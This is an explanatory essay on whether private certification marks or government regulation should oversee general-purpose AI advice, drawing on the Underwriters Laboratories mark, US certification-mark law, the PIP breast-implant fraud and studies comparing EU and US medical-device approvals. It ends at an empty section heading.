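# Private Certification Marks and Government Regulation as Oversight of General-Purpose AI Advice

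## What is a certification mark, and how does it differ from regulation?

A certification mark, or seal, is a sign that belongs to one organisation and appears on the products of others, such as the letters UL on the back of a toaster. A certifier decides whether a product meets the standard. Under statutory regulation, the main alternative, a legislature sets duties or lets an agency set them, and the agency or the courts enforce them. Both approaches now have advocates as ways to oversee general-purpose assistants, which are AI systems such as ChatGPT that answer requests on almost any subject and are not sold for one defined task. People ask these assistants for medical, legal, financial and technical advice, and some of the answers are wrong.

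Suppose someone having a heart attack at eleven at night feels tightness in the chest and asks an AI assistant whether it can wait until morning. The assistant replies that it sounds like indigestion and suggests seeing a doctor the next day.

The example is invented, but assistants do make this type of error. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, announced the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched the month before. The researchers wrote 60 patient scenarios and compared the tool's advice on urgency with physicians' judgement. Mount Sinai reported that the tool got textbook emergencies right but sent more than half of true emergencies to less urgent care than they needed. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* put the figure at 52%. The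 misses included diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) and impending respiratory failure, for which the tool advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. Only some of the 60 scenarios were emergencies, so the percentage is a poor guide to error rates among real users, and it is even less reliable as a guide to later models.

Before that night, a certifier could have tested the assistant on a set of emergencies, including chest pain, and withheld its seal until the assistant passed. After a bad answer, the certifier's main sanction is to withdraw the seal. It cannot fine the developer, and it has no power over an assistant that never carried the seal.

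An agency with the necessary statutory powers can demand evidence before launch, order changes, impose fines or take a product off the market, even if the firm never volunteered for oversight. Many product laws apply according to a product's intended purpose ("intended use" in US law), which is the use its maker claims for it. A developer that claims no medical use for its assistant may therefore stay outside a medical device law, however people use it. Courts usually decide compensation for the patient. A certification mark can acquire legal force there if a legislature grants a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from some or all liability when it has met a stated standard.

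### The five jobs in an oversight system

Oversight requires several jobs that different bodies can do, so policymakers have more options than a choice between a private seal and a government agency. The jobs are writing the standard, testing the product against it, deciding from the results whether the product passes (certification in the strict sense), and punishing breaches. Someone should also check that the certifier or laboratory is competent and independent, and a formal finding that it is both is called accreditation.

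| Job | Voluntary mark | Mandatory private certificate | Direct agency approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The certifier or a private standards body | Legislature or agency sets requirements; standards bodies often fill in the detail | Legislature and agency |
| Testing | The certifier or a laboratory it trusts | The maker or a private laboratory | Usually the maker, which submits its data |
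| Certifying | The certifier | A private certifier with government approval | The agency |
| Accrediting the certifier | A private or public accreditation body, or nobody | A public authority, sometimes with an accreditation body | No equivalent; legislature and courts oversee the agency |
| Punishing breaches | The certifier withdraws the mark; courts can stop misuse | The certifier withdraws the certificate; agency and courts punish | The agency and the courts |

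A mark in the first column can have a public owner. The US Environmental Protection Agency owns ENERGY STAR, the American label for efficient appliances, but manufacturers may do without it. Jeanne Fromer's *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (2017) gives an American example for the middle column. The federal workplace safety agency approves private testing laboratories, and employers may not use certain products until one of those laboratories has approved them. Similarly, European member states designate certifiers called notified bodies, and certain products need a certificate from one before they can be sold. Prescription drugs in the United States belong in the last column.

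A voluntary mark can become compulsory in practice without any change in the law. American film ratings are voluntary certification marks, but many cinemas refuse to show unrated films, so most commercial producers submit their films for rating. An AI seal could become just as hard to refuse if hospitals or insurers required it.

The table also leaves out the decision about what the standard is for, which comes before all five jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the Certification Working Group, made up of experts brought together by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum, defines certification as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, or its staff, systems or products, meets specified objective standards. The group criticises early management standards for AI because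 they described in detail how a firm should make decisions but left open whether the aim was safety, efficiency or profit. It argues that governments should settle the aim because standards committees lack the legitimacy to do so.

Chest pain illustrates the report's argument about aims. An assistant that sends everyone with chest pain to the emergency department will never miss a heart attack, but some of those trips will be needless. How many needless trips are worth one caught emergency depends on values and money, so laboratory tests can't settle it. The report also recommends that governments stimulate demand for certification, but some of its contributors work for firms that sell audits, which is a reason to discount that recommendation. The argument about aims is more persuasive because it would leave the most important decision to someone other than the auditors.

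### What American law requires of a certification mark

In the United States, certification marks are part of trademark law. The *Trademark Act of 1946*, better known as the Lanham Act, lets certifiers register their marks under mostly the same rules as trademarks (15 U.S.C. § 1054). Section 1127 defines a certification mark as any word, name, symbol or device that someone other than its owner uses, or that the owner genuinely intends others to use, to certify the origin, material, mode of manufacture, "quality, accuracy, or other characteristics" of that person's goods or services. It may also certify that union members did the work. The definition covers services and includes accuracy, so it does not rule out a mark for an AI assistant's answers.

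The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Certification mark applications* uses a dishwasher to show how a certification mark differs from an ordinary trademark. The LG logo identifies the machine's maker. The ENERGY STAR label shows that the Environmental Protection Agency, which sells no dishwashers, has certified the machine's energy efficiency. An applicant for a certification mark must declare that it does not produce or market the certified goods or services and that it exercises legitimate control over the mark. It must also file a copy of its certification standards.

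A certifier that breaks the conditions can lose its registration at any time. Section 1064, the U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration*, contains four grounds specific to certification marks:

- the owner does not control how others use the mark;
- the owner makes or markets the goods or services that carry it;
- the owner lets others use it for some purpose other than certifying;
- the owner "discriminately refuses to certify" a product that meets the standard.

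Anyone who believes that the registration damages them may petition, and so may the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency.

The bans on selling and on discriminatory refusal mostly protect producers by keeping a certifier from using the mark against a rival. The control requirement protects buyers, because it is meant to keep the mark off products that fail the standard. But none of the grounds for cancellation in section 1064 concerns stringency, meaning how much a standard demands and how hard it is to pass without meeting it. The section would not stop a certifier from registering a mark for assistants that answer in complete sentences.

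The Patent and Trademark Office's appeal board has confirmed that it will not judge a standard's merits. In 2012 a watch manufacturer sought to cancel the SWISS MADE mark, arguing among other things that some of the mark's requirements were unnecessary. According to Fromer, the board replied that a mark's validity does not depend on whether the board or anyone else "likes the standards, or sees the need for them".

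More importantly, Fromer finds that officials barely enforce the conditions that do exist. The trademark office accepts, in her words, "a wisp of information" as a certifier's standard. The Orthodox Union, the largest American certifier of kosher food, registered a mark certifying little more than that its rabbis had supervised production. That standard was loose enough for it to refuse to certify a Manhattan restaurant called Jezebel until the owners changed the name, although its public explanations of kosher certification concerned only food. Certifiers can also change a precise standard. The Swiss watch industry raised the share of a watch movement's value that must come from Swiss components from 50% to 60%, while the standard on the American register remained geographical origin in Switzerland. Mark owners must now report revised standards when they renew a registration, but in no more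 detail than before.

The ban on selling also leaves a gap, because a trade association can own a mark that certifies its members' products. The Motion Picture Association of America, whose members were the six major Hollywood studios when Fromer wrote, can own the marks for film ratings because it makes no films itself. Fromer cites David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson, who compared the association's ratings with those of an independent website. After accounting for the independents' taste for controversial material, they found that the major studios were still 7.1% less likely to receive the restrictive R rating. That looks like capture, in which an overseer's decisions shift towards the interests of those it oversees, though Fromer allows that big studios may simply argue their cases better. A trade association of AI developers could presumably own a seal in the same way.

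It is unclear how far Fromer's argument carries over to AI advice. It rests on three case studies, and she concedes that each has an innocent explanation. She is also mainly concerned with certifiers that unfairly exclude applicants, whereas the obvious worry about a health assistant is a certifier that approves everyone. A vague standard makes either easy, but the closer precedent for leniency is a case Fromer mentions only in passing. The owner of a MADE IN USA mark granted it to businesses without checking where they made their goods, and in 2014 it agreed with the FTC to drop its deceptive claims.

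So an agency can act against an empty seal, but private parties have a harder time. Rubin (2019) describes a "rights-remedies gap" in which the law forbids many violations of the certification mark rules but gives victims few remedies. Cancelling a mark only removes its registration. Fromer proposes that certifiers publish their tests, explain their decisions, invite comment on revisions and submit to random audits. She does not want the government to write the standards, and points to the federal "organic" label, which took more than a decade of argument to produce and soon drew complaints that it was out of date.

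### Why advice creates a demand for seals

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Medical advice is the usual example. Suppose someone with tightness in the chest is advised to wait, and the tightness is gone by morning. The advice may have been sound, or it may have been reckless and the person lucky, and that person cannot tell which. Legal advice can be even harder to judge, since a flaw in a will may come to light only after the person who asked about it has died. A dangerous fault in a toaster is easier to recognize, because the buyer can see it catch fire.

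Fromer notes that certification is most useful where a quality matters to buyers but they cannot easily check it. A seal can also help an unknown firm win customers who would otherwise stay with a famous name. But a buyer who cannot judge the advice cannot judge the seal either. Users are likely to discover a certifier's poor work if a missing quality makes the product fail in use, though even careful buyers mostly will not if the quality is invisible. Buyers may also misread an honest seal. Fromer suggests that people could take the Good Housekeeping seal to mean that a product is worth buying, when it shows only that the product performs as intended. For credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use, accreditation and outside enforcement must therefore provide much of the check on certifiers that disappointed customers provide for products like toasters.

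A need for reassurance does not guarantee a market for certification. In 2024, the Certification Working Group listed weak demand among the main obstacles to AI certification, since certifiers will not invest in tests and trained staff until they expect someone to pay.

These problems would apply even to a chatbot that only did triage. With a general-purpose assistant, certifiers must also decide what to test. Performance can vary between tasks even within medicine. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. A single seal for "medical advice" would cover both diagnosis and treatment, and the same assistant also drafts contracts and explains wiring. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), Miranda Bogen and colleagues describe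 proposals that range from checks on simple systems with one well-defined use to tests of complex systems with many possible uses and harms. Some proposals would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or their developers. A narrow scope makes testing easier but can also make it ineffective. Bogen and colleagues cite New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

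Assistants are also dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Someone who asks which common medicines are dangerous together may be a parent clearing out a cabinet or a person planning a poisoning, and the accurate answer is the same for both. The poisoner's victim suffers third-party harm, which is harm to people who neither bought nor used the product. A voluntary seal works mostly because buyers prefer products that carry it, but the poisoner has no such preference and the victim isn't a buyer. A statutory duty can bind the developer whether or not customers care about it.

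## How did the Underwriters Laboratories mark come to be trusted?

The mark of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) grew out of advice to fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned. Before the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds because miles of new electrical wiring ran close to walls of jute and plaster. They brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who worked for insurers in Boston, and wrote the policies partly because of his inspections. In 1894 he opened a testing laboratory above a fire patrol station. His equipment cost $350, and two regional insurers' organisations gave him "modest support", according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*.

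Merrill's first report, dated 24 March 1894, went against the applicant, a manufacturer who claimed that its asbestos paper was fireproof and nonabsorbent. Merrill agreed that the paper was fireproof but found that it absorbed moisture and was no use as an insulator. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, records 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000. When Merrill incorporated the laboratory in 1901, its charter let it contract with manufacturers to recommend their appliances to insurance organisations, rather than to shoppers.

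### From insurers' money to manufacturers' fees

In 1917 UL separated its finances from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' association that had helped fund it, and relied on fees from manufacturers. A certifier that depends on its clients' fees has a reason to be lenient, since a disappointed client may not come back.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) suggests why the mark stayed trusted after manufacturers began paying for the tests. He argues that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to insurers, who lost money if it was wrong. Manufacturers can pay today, in his view, because buyers want serious tests, since they are usually the people a product might hurt.

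The authorised history supports only part of this account. Some electrical manufacturers backed the laboratory from the start, and by 1916 applicants were already paying for tests, pass or fail. Much of the mark's growth also came around the time of the split and after it, as UL went from issuing 50 million labels a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923. But the insurers kept their influence when they stopped paying. UL sent favourable results to insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins. Councils of outside experts, many of them prominent underwriters, had to approve the engineers' findings. From 1921 to 1938, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired the board.

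Manufacturers were paying for an opinion that was worth little to them unless insurers believed it. That probably did more to keep UL strict than the source of its income did. By UL's own account, about half the products submitted in this period passed, and UL took pride in not working as a consultant on the ones that failed.

A for-profit company took over UL's testing business in 2012, and since 2022 the old organisation has had three parts with separate names. Two are non-profits. UL Research Institutes does research, and UL Standards & Engagement writes standards. The third, UL Solutions, tests and certifies products and has been listed on the New York Stock Exchange since April 2024. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of about $3.1 billion from more than 80,000 customers. UL Standards & Engagement controls most of the votes in UL Solutions, but UL Solutions owns the mark.

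The separation between writing standards and selling tests is therefore only partial. The non-profit that writes the standards doesn't sell tests, but it controls and has a financial stake in UL Solutions, which does. UL Solutions also tells investors that its business risks include regulatory changes that would reduce the number of required inspections, tests or certifications. Such disclosures are normal, but this one shows that the company has a commercial interest in compulsory testing, so it isn't a neutral source on the subject.

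### How a product earns the mark and keeps it

Clock radios are a good example because John Drengenberg, a UL engineer who began handling projects in 1966, later described testing them. The steps below combine his account with the current procedure for laboratories recognised by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency.

1. Application. The manufacturer asks one or more laboratories for a price and a timetable. The laboratory replies with a list of the documents and samples it needs.
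2. Standard. The laboratory tests against a published standard for that type of product. UL Research Institutes' *129 Years* dates UL's first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, to 1903, and counts more than 1,700 since. Panels that include outside experts now take part from the first draft.
3. Sample testing. Engineers try to make the sample fail in the ways that the standard describes. In one of Drengenberg's tests, an impact cracked the bottom of a radio so badly that a person could reach in and touch a live part. The manufacturer reinforced the case.
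4. First factory inspection. OSHA expects the laboratory to visit the factory before it certifies anything, to confirm that production units will meet the standard as the sample did.
5. Listing. The laboratory issues the certificate and authorises the manufacturer to put the mark on each unit. UL calls this "listing" when it has evaluated the product for all reasonably foreseeable hazards, and "classification" when it has looked only at some, such as shock and fire.
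6. Factory visits. Inspectors return without warning and compare what is coming off the line with what the laboratory approved. UL counted 254,000 factory inspections in a year in the late 1970s, when it was issuing about 2 billion marks.
7. Withdrawal. If production has drifted from the approved design, the manufacturer has to correct it or stop using the mark, and the laboratory can end the authorisation. That does nothing about units already in people's homes, which stay there unless the manufacturer or an agency recalls them.

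Several months after the impact test, Drengenberg turned over a radio of the same style in a Sears store and found the reinforcing piece. He could check UL's work by looking at one radio because the others were built the same way.

### Codes, inspectors and big customers

No federal law requires a safety test before sale for most household appliances, and much of the pressure on manufacturers to test comes from rules made by other bodies. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body of which Merrill was once president, publishes the National Electrical Code, which states and cities adopt as law. Local inspectors commonly look for a laboratory's mark before they approve an installation, although local governments can generally decide to what extent they accept one, according to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

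Large retailers add to the pressure. Sears sold thousands of UL-certified products, and the hardware chain Lowe's made UL its preferred certifier in 2003. After the Second World War, European manufacturers struggled to sell in America without the UL label, even though it was voluntary. In 1956 the US government asked UL to send a vice president to Europe to find a remedy, and UL eventually authorised several European testing agencies to make its factory visits.

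In workplaces the legal backing is more direct. OSHA bars employers from using 39 types of product, including many kinds of electrical equipment, without a recognised laboratory's approval. A factory owner who installs an unapproved machine risks a penalty. OSHA has no authority over manufacturers, but they get their machines certified anyway because most of the likely customers are employers.

OSHA's rules once gave UL a near-monopoly by explicitly or implicitly requiring certification by UL or Factory Mutual, another laboratory with insurance roots. OSHA records that other testing organisations complained of economic losses. MET Laboratories, a Baltimore firm, sued in the 1980s and won. In 1988 OSHA set up a programme under which any qualified body could apply to become a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL), and MET became the first the following year. There were 19 by January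 2020, according to *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) by Intertek, one of UL's main rivals.

The programme is an example of accreditation by a public agency. OSHA's *Definition and Requirements for a National Recognized Testing Laboratory* requires factory inspections, field checks on the use of the mark, fair handling of complaints, and complete independence from the manufacturers and from the employers who must use approved equipment. OSHA recognises each laboratory only for particular standards and sites, audits it regularly and makes it apply for renewal every five years. UL must apply to OSHA like any other laboratory, and in February 2026 OSHA's *UL LLC* (2026) announced UL's application for a wider scope.

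Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Recognizes Norway Site for Product Safety Testing and Certification* (2026) describes a recent review. OSHA staff visited a laboratory in 2025 and found that it did not meet some of the requirements, problems the agency says the company has since addressed. The inspectors were evidently looking for faults, but when OSHA then invited public comments, it received none.

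The rule requires "complete independence" but allows a manufacturer to choose and pay the laboratory. OSHA treats every laboratory recognised for a given standard as equally capable of applying it, so they compete on price, speed and service. They must all test against the written standard, often one that UL wrote, which limits how lenient a rival can be.

Competition still changed UL. Its president from 2001 to 2004, Loring Knoblauch, had a mandate to make it more competitive. He cut 2,400 people and hired 2,500, so by 2004 nearly half the staff had worked there for less than four years. UL's authorised history calls the result a "brain drain", and UL later rehired some of the people it had let go.

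### Asbestos, batteries and fakes

The asbestos paper of 1894 failed its test, but asbestos itself did well. Later work by UL and other fire experts helped make it popular in houses and schools, and it turned out to be deadly to people who inhaled it. The tests accurately measured resistance to fire, but nobody had asked the laboratory to test whether asbestos was safe to inhale.

UL has also been slow to deal with hazards within its remit. Critics accused it of being too close to its clients and too slow to correct problems with halogen lamps, sprinklers, smoke detectors and pop-up toasters. The authorised history, which is likely to favour UL, reports that UL retested the products and revised its recommendations to everyone's satisfaction.

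A better-documented failure involved the lithium-ion batteries in hoverboards, the two-wheeled self-balancing scooters that sold in large numbers before Christmas 2015, when UL had no standard for them. Between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household products, received reports of 52 hoverboard fires in 24 states. Early in 2016 UL published requirements for the boards' electrical systems, known as UL 2272. In February the CPSC warned manufacturers and importers that it would regard boards that didn't meet them as defective, and in July ten firms recalled about half a million boards. UL 2272 covered the battery, charger and electrical drive, but not the risk of riders falling off.

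Baron Whitaker, UL's president in the early 1970s, had described a reason for such delays decades earlier. He told Congress that manufacturers resist stricter requirements unless accident data show that a product's design is to blame. If he was right, a standard for a new type of product will often have to wait until people have been hurt.

The e-bike standard, UL 2849, arrived in 2020, after the bikes had been on sale for years. Certification was optional, and cheap uncertified bikes and replacement batteries continued to sell. New York City's fire department counted 104 lithium-ion battery fires and 4 deaths in 2021, then 220 fires and 6 deaths in 2022. In March 2023 the city passed Local Law 39, which from that September banned the sale, lease or rental of e-bikes not certified to UL 2849. The law set similar requirements for electric scooters and for batteries sold separately. Any accredited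 laboratory could do the testing, not just UL.

Deaths reached 18 in 2023 and fell to 6 in 2024, but the number of fires rose slightly, from 268 to 277. Those figures alone are weak evidence that the law reduced deaths, since it did nothing about uncertified batteries that people already owned, and the city was also running safety campaigns and inspecting repair shops. We can learn more about the mark from the years before the law, when voluntary demand for certified batteries was too weak. Weil's condition that buyers are also the likely victims held only in part. A delivery worker who bought a cheap battery saved money, but a fire could kill a neighbour who had no say in the purchase.

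Counterfeiters can undermine trust in a mark even when the standard behind it is sound. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) introduced holographic labels in 1993 and began working with the US Customs Service in 1995. In 1997 customs officers seized more than two million products with a retail value above $40 million. UL puts counterfeits at less than 0.01 per cent of the 14 billion UL marks on new products that year. That looks too low, because it implies fewer than 1.4 million counterfeits, and customs seized more than that without counting any that got through. Counterfeits were still rare as a share of all marks, but UL needed officers with the power to seize goods to keep them rare.

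### Five conditions for a working mark

One organisation's career can't prove what makes certification succeed, and UL's history is unusually dependent on UL's own telling of it. It does suggest five conditions, each specific enough to check against another kind of product:

1. The product is stable. The unit a customer uses next year is the same, in everything that affects safety, as the sample in the laboratory.
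2. The hazard is physical and known in advance. The people writing the standard can name the ways in which the product might injure someone, and they agree on what counts as an injury.
3. The test is repeatable. Two competent laboratories that test the same product against the same standard reach the same verdict.
4. The buyer is also the likely victim. Failing that, someone else who bears the cost of the harm, as fire insurers did, insists on the mark.
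5. The law backs the mark. Public authorities can check the certifier, punish counterfeiters and, where buyers don't care enough, forbid the sale or use of uncertified products.

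## What happened when Europe let private bodies approve medical devices?

A company can't sell pacemakers in the European Union without a certificate from a notified body, whereas American manufacturers can sell most toasters without a UL mark. The law therefore backs the notified body's certificate more firmly than it ever backed UL's, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier. Critics first complained that notified bodies approved too many devices, and more recently that they take too long to approve them.

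### From application to CE mark

A company that has designed a new artificial hip starts by working out the hip's risk class under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, the EU's current law. Class I covers simple products such as wheelchairs, and most of their makers just declare that the product complies. Hearing aids are in class IIa and ventilators in class IIb. Class III is for the riskiest devices, including pacemakers, breast implants and artificial hips. Makers of devices in class IIa or above need a notified body, as do makers of a few class I products, such as sterile dressings.

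The company may pick any notified body that is qualified to assess hip implants, in its own country or another. It may not apply to two at once, and if it withdraws an application, the notified body has to tell the others. Without those rules, it could apply to all of them and keep the most lenient decision. The rules still let it make informal inquiries with several bodies before it applies.

Next, the company gives the notified body a technical file containing the design, the materials, a risk analysis, test results and the clinical evidence. The notified body reviews the file to check that the design is sound. To check that the factory can make the same hip every time, it also audits the company's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, controlling production and handling complaints.

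If both are satisfactory, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The company puts the letters CE on the hip, next to the notified body's four-digit number, and can then sell it in every member state. A wheelchair has the letters without a number, so a buyer cannot tell from CE alone whether anyone outside the company has checked the product. The notified body returns for a routine audit at least once a year and must also visit unannounced at least once every five years.

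Public authorities supervise both the certifiers and the products. Each member state has an authority that designates and monitors the certifiers, which are called notified bodies. National regulators watch devices already on sale and can order a company to stop selling one. A French regulator may therefore be responsible for a French factory whose certifier answers to an authority in Germany.

### The two American routes

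In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) itself decides whether a device can be sold, but it does not examine every device closely. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) reviewed 20 studies and reports on the US and European systems. It found that about two-thirds of newly marketed devices, such as stethoscopes, were exempt from formal FDA evaluation.

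The stricter of the two main routes is premarket approval, which the FDA intends for the highest-risk devices. The manufacturer normally has to run clinical trials and convince the agency that the device is safe and effective. Only about 1% of newly marketed devices went through this process.

In the United States, most moderate-risk devices, such as CT scanners, reach the market through a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, usually without a clinical trial. The older device may itself have reached the market because it resembled a still older one, so small differences can add up until a new device is very different from any that has been tested in patients.

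Europe's standard for high-risk devices was lower than the U.S. standard for premarket approval. According to Kramer and colleagues, it required more limited testing to show that a device worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. This complicates every comparison below, because Europe and the United States differed in how much proof they required as well as in who judged it.

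### The PIP breast implants

Jean-Claude Mas, a former medical sales representative, founded Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in the south of France in 1991. It became the world's third-largest maker of breast implants. PIP had declared that it filled its implants with a medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier, which cost about €35 a litre. It could make its own gel from industrial silicone for about €5 a litre. From 2001 it put this gel in most of its implants, although Mas told investigators that he had ordered staff to hide the truth as early as 1993.

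PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German company. It reviewed PIP's design file, which named the approved gel, and audited PIP's quality system. Between November 1998 and March 2008 its auditors visited the factory eight times, always by appointment. Mas said that PIP hid the ingredients of its own gel to escape detection. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or inspect the business records, which might have shown that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. The rules of the time allowed surprise visits but did not require them. Courts have since disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

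Surgeons noticed the problem before any overseer did. Doctors began reporting unusually high rupture rates in 2007, according to the study *Poly Implant Prothèse silicone breast implants*. French surgeons made more complaints in 2009. In March 2010 the French regulator inspected the factory and found the industrial silicone. It then suspended the marketing, distribution and use of the implants, according to *Comparison of the Explantation Rate of Poly Implant Prothèse, Allergan, and Pérouse*. TÜV Rheinland's certificate remained valid until that month.

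Several hundred thousand women had received the implants, including about 30,000 in France and an estimated 30,000 to 40,000 in Britain. In December 2011 the French government recommended that all the French patients have them removed, at an estimated public cost of €60 million. The implants ruptured more often than other brands, but estimates of the rupture rate vary widely. When French surgeons removed implants as a precaution from women on an early register, they found ruptures in 43 of 672 cases, or 6.4%. Two British surgeons who audited 453 patients put the rate between 16% and 34%, compared with less than 1% for other brands.

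The gel proved less poisonous than many women had feared. British tests in 2012 found high levels of certain silicone compounds but no toxic effect on cells or genes, and French authorities found no proven link with cancer. Women still suffered leaks, inflammation and second operations. Mas received a four-year prison sentence in 2013.

The public agencies did not perform especially well. The French regulator acted about three years after the first reports, and its British counterpart received a complaint in 2009 and took no action at the time. The FDA did better. It inspected PIP in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline-filled implants in America, and sent Mas a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults. This shows that an inspection could find serious problems at PIP while the company held a valid European certificate. It does not prove that FDA inspectors would have caught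 the later fraud, because the letter did not concern the industrial silicone.

The PIP case shows that audits of procedures can miss a company that keeps two sets of practices, especially if it knows when the auditors are coming. UL's surprise visits, by contrast, included a look at the goods themselves. An auditor who only read an AI developer's testing procedures could be deceived in much the same way as TÜV Rheinland was. PIP was unusually determined to cheat, however, so this one fraud is little evidence of how notified bodies treat honest companies.

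### A fake hip and a fruit net

TÜV Rheinland could say that PIP had deceived it, but two groups of journalists offered notified bodies products whose faults were visible in the paperwork.

In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a Chinese manufacturer that wanted to sell a metal-on-metal artificial hip. Its file described a design similar to hips that manufacturers had already recalled because they shed metal into patients' bodies. A Czech notified body indicated it was ready to approve the hip. Two years later the Dutch television journalist Jet Schouten presented notified bodies with a file for a pelvic mesh, a net that surgeons implant to support weakened tissue. She used the netting from a bag of mandarin oranges as her sample and also got encouraging answers.

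Neither product went on sale, and a later check might have stopped both. The reporters were looking for lenient certifiers, so their success isn't evidence of how the average notified body behaved. But a real manufacturer with a defective hip implant could have done the same, and a single certificate would have let it sell the implant throughout the EU. When companies can choose their certifier, the standards of the most lenient one may matter more than the average standard.

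### Did patients in Europe fare worse?

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known comparison of European and US approvals. It covers 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and includes safety alerts and recalls found in a search up to January 2016. Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States.

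This raw comparison could mislead if, for example, European approvals came earlier or included more heart devices. After adjusting for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size, among other factors, Hwang and colleagues estimated that devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The data are consistent with a moderate or very large difference, but hard to reconcile with no difference.

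Of the 232 devices, 103 had not reached the American market, and some of those may have been weaker products. The statistical model accounted for them separately, but the raw percentages do not. Alerts are also an imperfect measure of harm, because they depend on someone noticing a fault and reporting it. Failures in Europe could just as well have gone unreported. All 77 devices in the American-first group were approved in both markets, so regulators in either could issue alerts about them, while only European regulators were monitoring the 103.

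It is much harder to say how much of the difference private certification caused. Companies launched in Europe first partly because European law required less evidence, and a public agency applying the same law might have approved the same devices. The study is good evidence against the European system as a whole in those years, but weaker evidence against notified bodies themselves, and it can't show how they perform under the stricter 2017 law.

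Notified bodies did not publish their reasons for approving devices, which limits what researchers can know. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, wanted to compare the evidence behind European and American approvals. They could not get the clinical data that notified bodies had used, so they used assessments Austria had made when deciding whether to pay for the same treatments. Of the 27 devices with new CE marks that they examined, only seven also had FDA approval, and Europe had approved devices three to seven years before the United States.

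Other requests for information also mostly failed. Kramer and colleagues describe a British study whose researchers asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details such as the name of the approving body and the clinical data. Four makers supplied them. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* includes one notified body's explanation. Although it had the legal power to keep dangerous implants off the market, the body described itself as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer" and sided with its customer in treating the clinical data as commercially sensitive.

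### The case for the European system

Supporters of the European system argue that patients got useful devices sooner. One study that Kramer and colleagues reviewed traced 23 devices that both Europe and the FDA had approved. Europe approved all of them first, by an average of 3.5 years. Another study in their review found an average gap of about three years for 46 devices that needed premarket approval in the United States, the process for devices whose failure could do the most harm. For lower-risk 510(k) devices, the gap was only about four months, and by 2010 it had almost disappeared.

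Even so, earlier approval could have saved lives if the devices worked. Europe approved five devices that the FDA later rejected, and the consultant who studied them found no reports of safety problems from France, Germany or Britain. Five devices are too few to support much of a conclusion, but a rejection does not prove that a device is dangerous.

The benefit to patients also depends on whether doctors use a device once it is available. In TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, a member of Hwang's team pointed to research suggesting that European doctors often waited for the results of American trials before recommending a new device. If so, European patients gained less from earlier approval than the approval dates suggest, and their doctors were relying on evidence that the stricter American system had required.

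The FDA also had failures, many of them under 510(k). A study of 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009, all for faults that could cause serious injury or death, found that 80 of the devices (71%) had been cleared through 510(k). That share alone is weak evidence against 510(k), because most devices take that route. A report funded by the device industry calculated that serious recalls affected 0.16% of devices cleared under 510(k) and 0.85% of those with premarket approval. Devices that need premarket approval are riskier to begin with, so these figures don't show that 510(k) was the safer process.

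Worse, the FDA let high-risk devices take the easier route, 510(k). Congress's audit office found that between 2003 and 2007 companies submitted 342 devices in the highest risk class this way, and the FDA cleared 228 of them. One well-known failure was the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip that the FDA cleared under 510(k) without a clinical trial. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it worldwide in 2010, together with a related model that had been on sale in Europe. *From Registry to Reality* recounts that the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, called for an end to 510(k) because the process could not assure that devices were safe and effective.

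Premarket approval was also less rigorous than its reputation suggested. Researchers examined 123 studies that companies had submitted to win approval for heart devices between 2000 and 2007. Only 27% of the studies were randomised, and 88% of their main outcomes were stand-ins for what matters to patients, such as whether a surgeon had placed a wire successfully rather than whether patients lived longer.

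In 2012 Kramer and colleagues concluded that it was unclear which system served patients better. Results that Hwang and colleagues published in 2016 favour the American system, or at least its requirement for trials of the riskiest devices. They give no support to the 510(k) pathway, under which a public agency could approve a device on little more than its resemblance to an older one.

### Stricter rules and a queue

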